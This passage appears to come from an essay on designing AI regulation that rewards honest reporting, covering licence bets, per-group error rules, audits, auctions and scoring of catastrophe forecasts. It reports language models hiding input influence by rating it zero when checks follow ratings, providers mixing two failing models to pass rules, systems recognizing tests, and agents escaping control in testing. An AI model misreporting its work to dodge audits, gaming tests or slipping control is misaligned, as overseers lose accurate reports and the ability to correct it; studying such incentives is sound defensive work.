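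One kind of licence works like a series of bets. It starts at the value of the fee, and each test result multiplies it by

1 + s × (result − required average),

where s is the size of the bet, which the provider chooses within limits. Suppose the fee is $10 million, the rule requires a system to succeed on more than 95% of tasks, and the provider chooses s = 0.5. A success (result 1) multiplies the licence by 1.025 and a failure (result 0) by 0.525. After 100 tasks, with a cap too high to matter, the expected earnings are:

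| True success rate | Expected earnings | Expected profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | $2.2 million | −$7.8 million |
| 95% | $10 million | 0 |
| 98% | $44 million | $34 million |

The provider with the 92% system can't avoid the expected loss by choosing a different bet. It may still profit by chance, but rarely by much. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) notes that under licences of this type, a product that fails the requirement has at most a 5% chance of earning 20 times the cost of the test.

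Singh and colleagues tested a licence on two image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. Most of the water birds in the training photographs appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by looking at the background. With a fee of 15 units and a cap of 250, the classifier that relied on backgrounds never earned back its fee, while the one trained to resist the shortcut reached the cap.

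This scheme resembles Spence's diploma, except that the cost is the same for everyone and the return is lower for bad systems. But it works only on providers that know roughly how good their systems are and want to maximize expected profit. A start-up might enter with a bad system because it is overconfident or because it gains something beyond the licence, such as attention from investors. Singh and colleagues also warn that the scheme could raise the cost of entering the market and so favor large companies.

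### How two bad models can beat a rule

Regulators cannot enforce every rule this way. Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist only if the set of forbidden results is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary. Convex means that if two systems both break the rule, a system that switches randomly between them must break it too.

Many reasonable rules lack this property. Suppose a rule says that a system's error rate must be under 8% for each of two groups of users:

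| System | Errors for group 1 | Errors for group 2 | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 12% | No |
| Model B | 12% | 2% | No |
| A random choice between A and B for each request | 7% | 7% | Yes |
| Model C | 7% | 7% | Yes |

A provider with two forbidden models can meet the rule by tossing a coin to choose between them for each request, without improving either one. The regulator might want to prohibit this and still allow Model C, but it can't tell the two apart if it sees only the outputs.

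The licence can't separate them either. The coin-tosser's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's. If the licence makes both A and B lose money, it also makes the coin-tosser and Model C lose money. The regulator therefore can't keep out both bad models without keeping out the good one.

Providers can exploit any checklist by mixing violations, because a system breaks the rule by failing any one item. Singh and colleagues simulated a regulator that tested evidence against three forbidden patterns one at a time. A provider that mixed the three patterns equally got a profitable licence. When the regulator also tested against every mixture of the patterns, the provider was better off not seeking a licence.

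The regulator can forbid all the mixtures, which is safe but excludes providers like the one with Model C. It can also replace the rule with a limit on the weighted average of the groups' error rates, which is enforceable. However, Models A and B both average 7%, so an 8% limit would allow the models that the original rule was meant to stop.

### When the report decides what gets checked

A scoring rule also loses its effect if the reporter can influence which statements are checked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models. A model answered a question and then rated from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input had influenced its answer. To check a rating, the researchers changed that part of the input three times and counted how often the answer changed. The model's penalty was the squared difference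 between its rating and this measured influence.

Checking every part takes a lot of work, so a verifier might concentrate on the parts that the model rated as most important. Suppose the true influence of one part is 0.5. Three trials measure it imprecisely, so even an honest rating has an expected penalty of about 0.08 if checked. A rating of zero would have an expected penalty of 0.33 if checked, but when the number of checks is proportional to the rating, nobody checks it. The model can therefore avoid any penalty by reporting zero, while an honest rating still risks one. If the chance of a check is the same whatever the model reports, the honest rating again has the lowest expected penalty.

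The researchers first used measurements from 4,000 answers by real models to calculate what a perfectly self-interested reporter would do. With proportional checks, the reporter rated 37% of the parts at zero to hide their influence, but it hid nothing when the checks were independent of the report. Under a mixed rule that assigned 10% of the checks regardless of the ratings, about 98% of its ratings were truthful. Paying a bonus for each verified part rated above zero led the reporter to claim influence for parts that had none.

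Five commercial language models followed the same pattern when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible report, nearly always hiding information under proportional checks and telling the truth under independent ones. When the models had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, they adapted much less. In repeated games with feedback, their reports moved in the predicted direction, but Zhang and colleagues consider these results only suggestive.

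The reporters in the experiment were models and a calculating program, not firms. A firm has staff who can work out its incentives, so it may behave more like the program than the unaided models, but the experiment can't confirm that.

The result need not conflict with the advice of Das and colleagues to audit the most profitable reports most often. In their model, a high report earned money, so an honest developer still came out ahead after an audit. In this experiment, a high rating earned nothing and only attracted checks. Reports of danger are more like the ratings in this experiment. If a regulator focused its inspections on the risks that developers rated highest, a developer could avoid inspection by understating a risk. Making some inspections random would reduce that temptation.

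A simulated trading desk provides weaker evidence for random checks. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), one language model proposed trades and another approved or rejected them, with random checks of the first model's claims. Few bad trades got through at any frequency of checking, even when the second model could check only a small number of claims, so the checks may not have been the main reason. The second model also rejected borderline proposals that came without checkable claims, so the first model had little to gain by leaving such claims out.

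### Auctioning approval

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) proposes a scheme that doesn't use developers' statements. Developers spend money to make their models safer or fairer, and a regulator tests the models itself. The regulator bans any model below a minimum standard, then pairs the rest at random and gives the better one in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because losers don't get back what they spent.

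With a minimum standard alone, every developer in the model spends just enough to pass. The premium makes it worthwhile to go further. If v is what the premium is worth to a developer and F(z) is the share of developers who value it at less than z, the developer's best spending is

cost of the minimum + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

Suppose the minimum costs $30 million and developers' valuations of the premium are spread evenly from zero to $20 million. The formula then simplifies to $30 million plus v²/40, with v in millions. A developer that values the premium at $10 million spends $32.5 million, and one that values it at $20 million spends $40 million. Average spending is about $33.3 million. Some developers that would otherwise have found the minimum too expensive also enter for a chance at the premium.

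According to the paper's abstract, the auction raises compliance, measured as spending on compliance, by 20% and participation by 15%. Both are upper figures that Bornstein and colleagues computed from the model with assumed valuations, without observing any companies.

The assumption that better compliance costs more has some support. In a test with photographs of faces, a classifier's errors became more equal between racial groups as the training data became more balanced. The gap score fell from 22.6 when the minority group made up 5% of the data to 9.4 when it made up half. Balanced data costs more to collect, so the result fits the assumption, but it covers only one measure of fairness in one small experiment.

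Because the regulator does the testing, a developer gains nothing by exaggerating in its own reports. It can still try to make its system look better on the test than it is in use, and the premium gives it more reason to. The model rules this out by assuming that spending on compliance produces real compliance, and that the regulator's test data resemble the developer's own. These assumptions are demanding when systems can recognize tests and developers can train for them. The proposal, listed by the ICLR machine-learning conference as *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*, also depends on institutions that don't exist yet. The University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market* notes that a government would first have to set up a regulatory body, and that researchers would have to develop agreed ways to measure safety.

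### Too few catastrophes to score

Outcome-based penalties work best when outcomes are frequent. deVadoss's simulations show how much larger an audit must be when outcomes are rare. If a system fails 2% of the time overall but 15% of the time for a small group that makes up 1% of its traffic, an ordinary audit of 400 tasks, with the 5% limit, certifies it 85% of the time. Checking the small group reliably takes 312 of its tasks, which means sampling about 31,200 tasks in total.

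For catastrophes, there may be no outcomes to calculate penalties from. Suppose a developer believes its models have a 0.1% chance of causing one this year but reports 0.01%. Under the quadratic rule, the lie raises the expected penalty by (0.0009)², or less than a millionth, of the penalty weight. Raising it by even $1 million a year would require a weight of about $1.2 trillion, and the developer would owe roughly that sum if the catastrophe happened.

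The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, does much better. It charges the weight times −ln(p), where p is the probability the developer gave to what happened. With a weight of about $710 million, the same lie costs $1 million a year, and after a catastrophe the liar would owe $6.6 billion, compared with $4.9 billion for an honest developer. The richest developers could pay that in an ordinary year, but a disaster might already have bankrupted them, and then the extra $1.7 billion would not deter lying. In every year without a disaster, the liar would also owe less than the honest developer, about $71,000 compared with $713,000.

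A regulator could instead ask for forecasts of more common events. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so a forecast of next quarter's number could soon be checked. But the developer does the counting, and it could make a low forecast look accurate by overlooking incidents. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves that if a profitable false report can't be detected, no finite penalty makes honesty the best choice. The remedies it lists are to improve detection, to stop accepting that kind of report, or to tolerate the false reports. Refusing the reports may be the most realistic remedy for stated probabilities of catastrophe, since a regulator can decline to give a developer any credit for a number that no outcome is likely to test.
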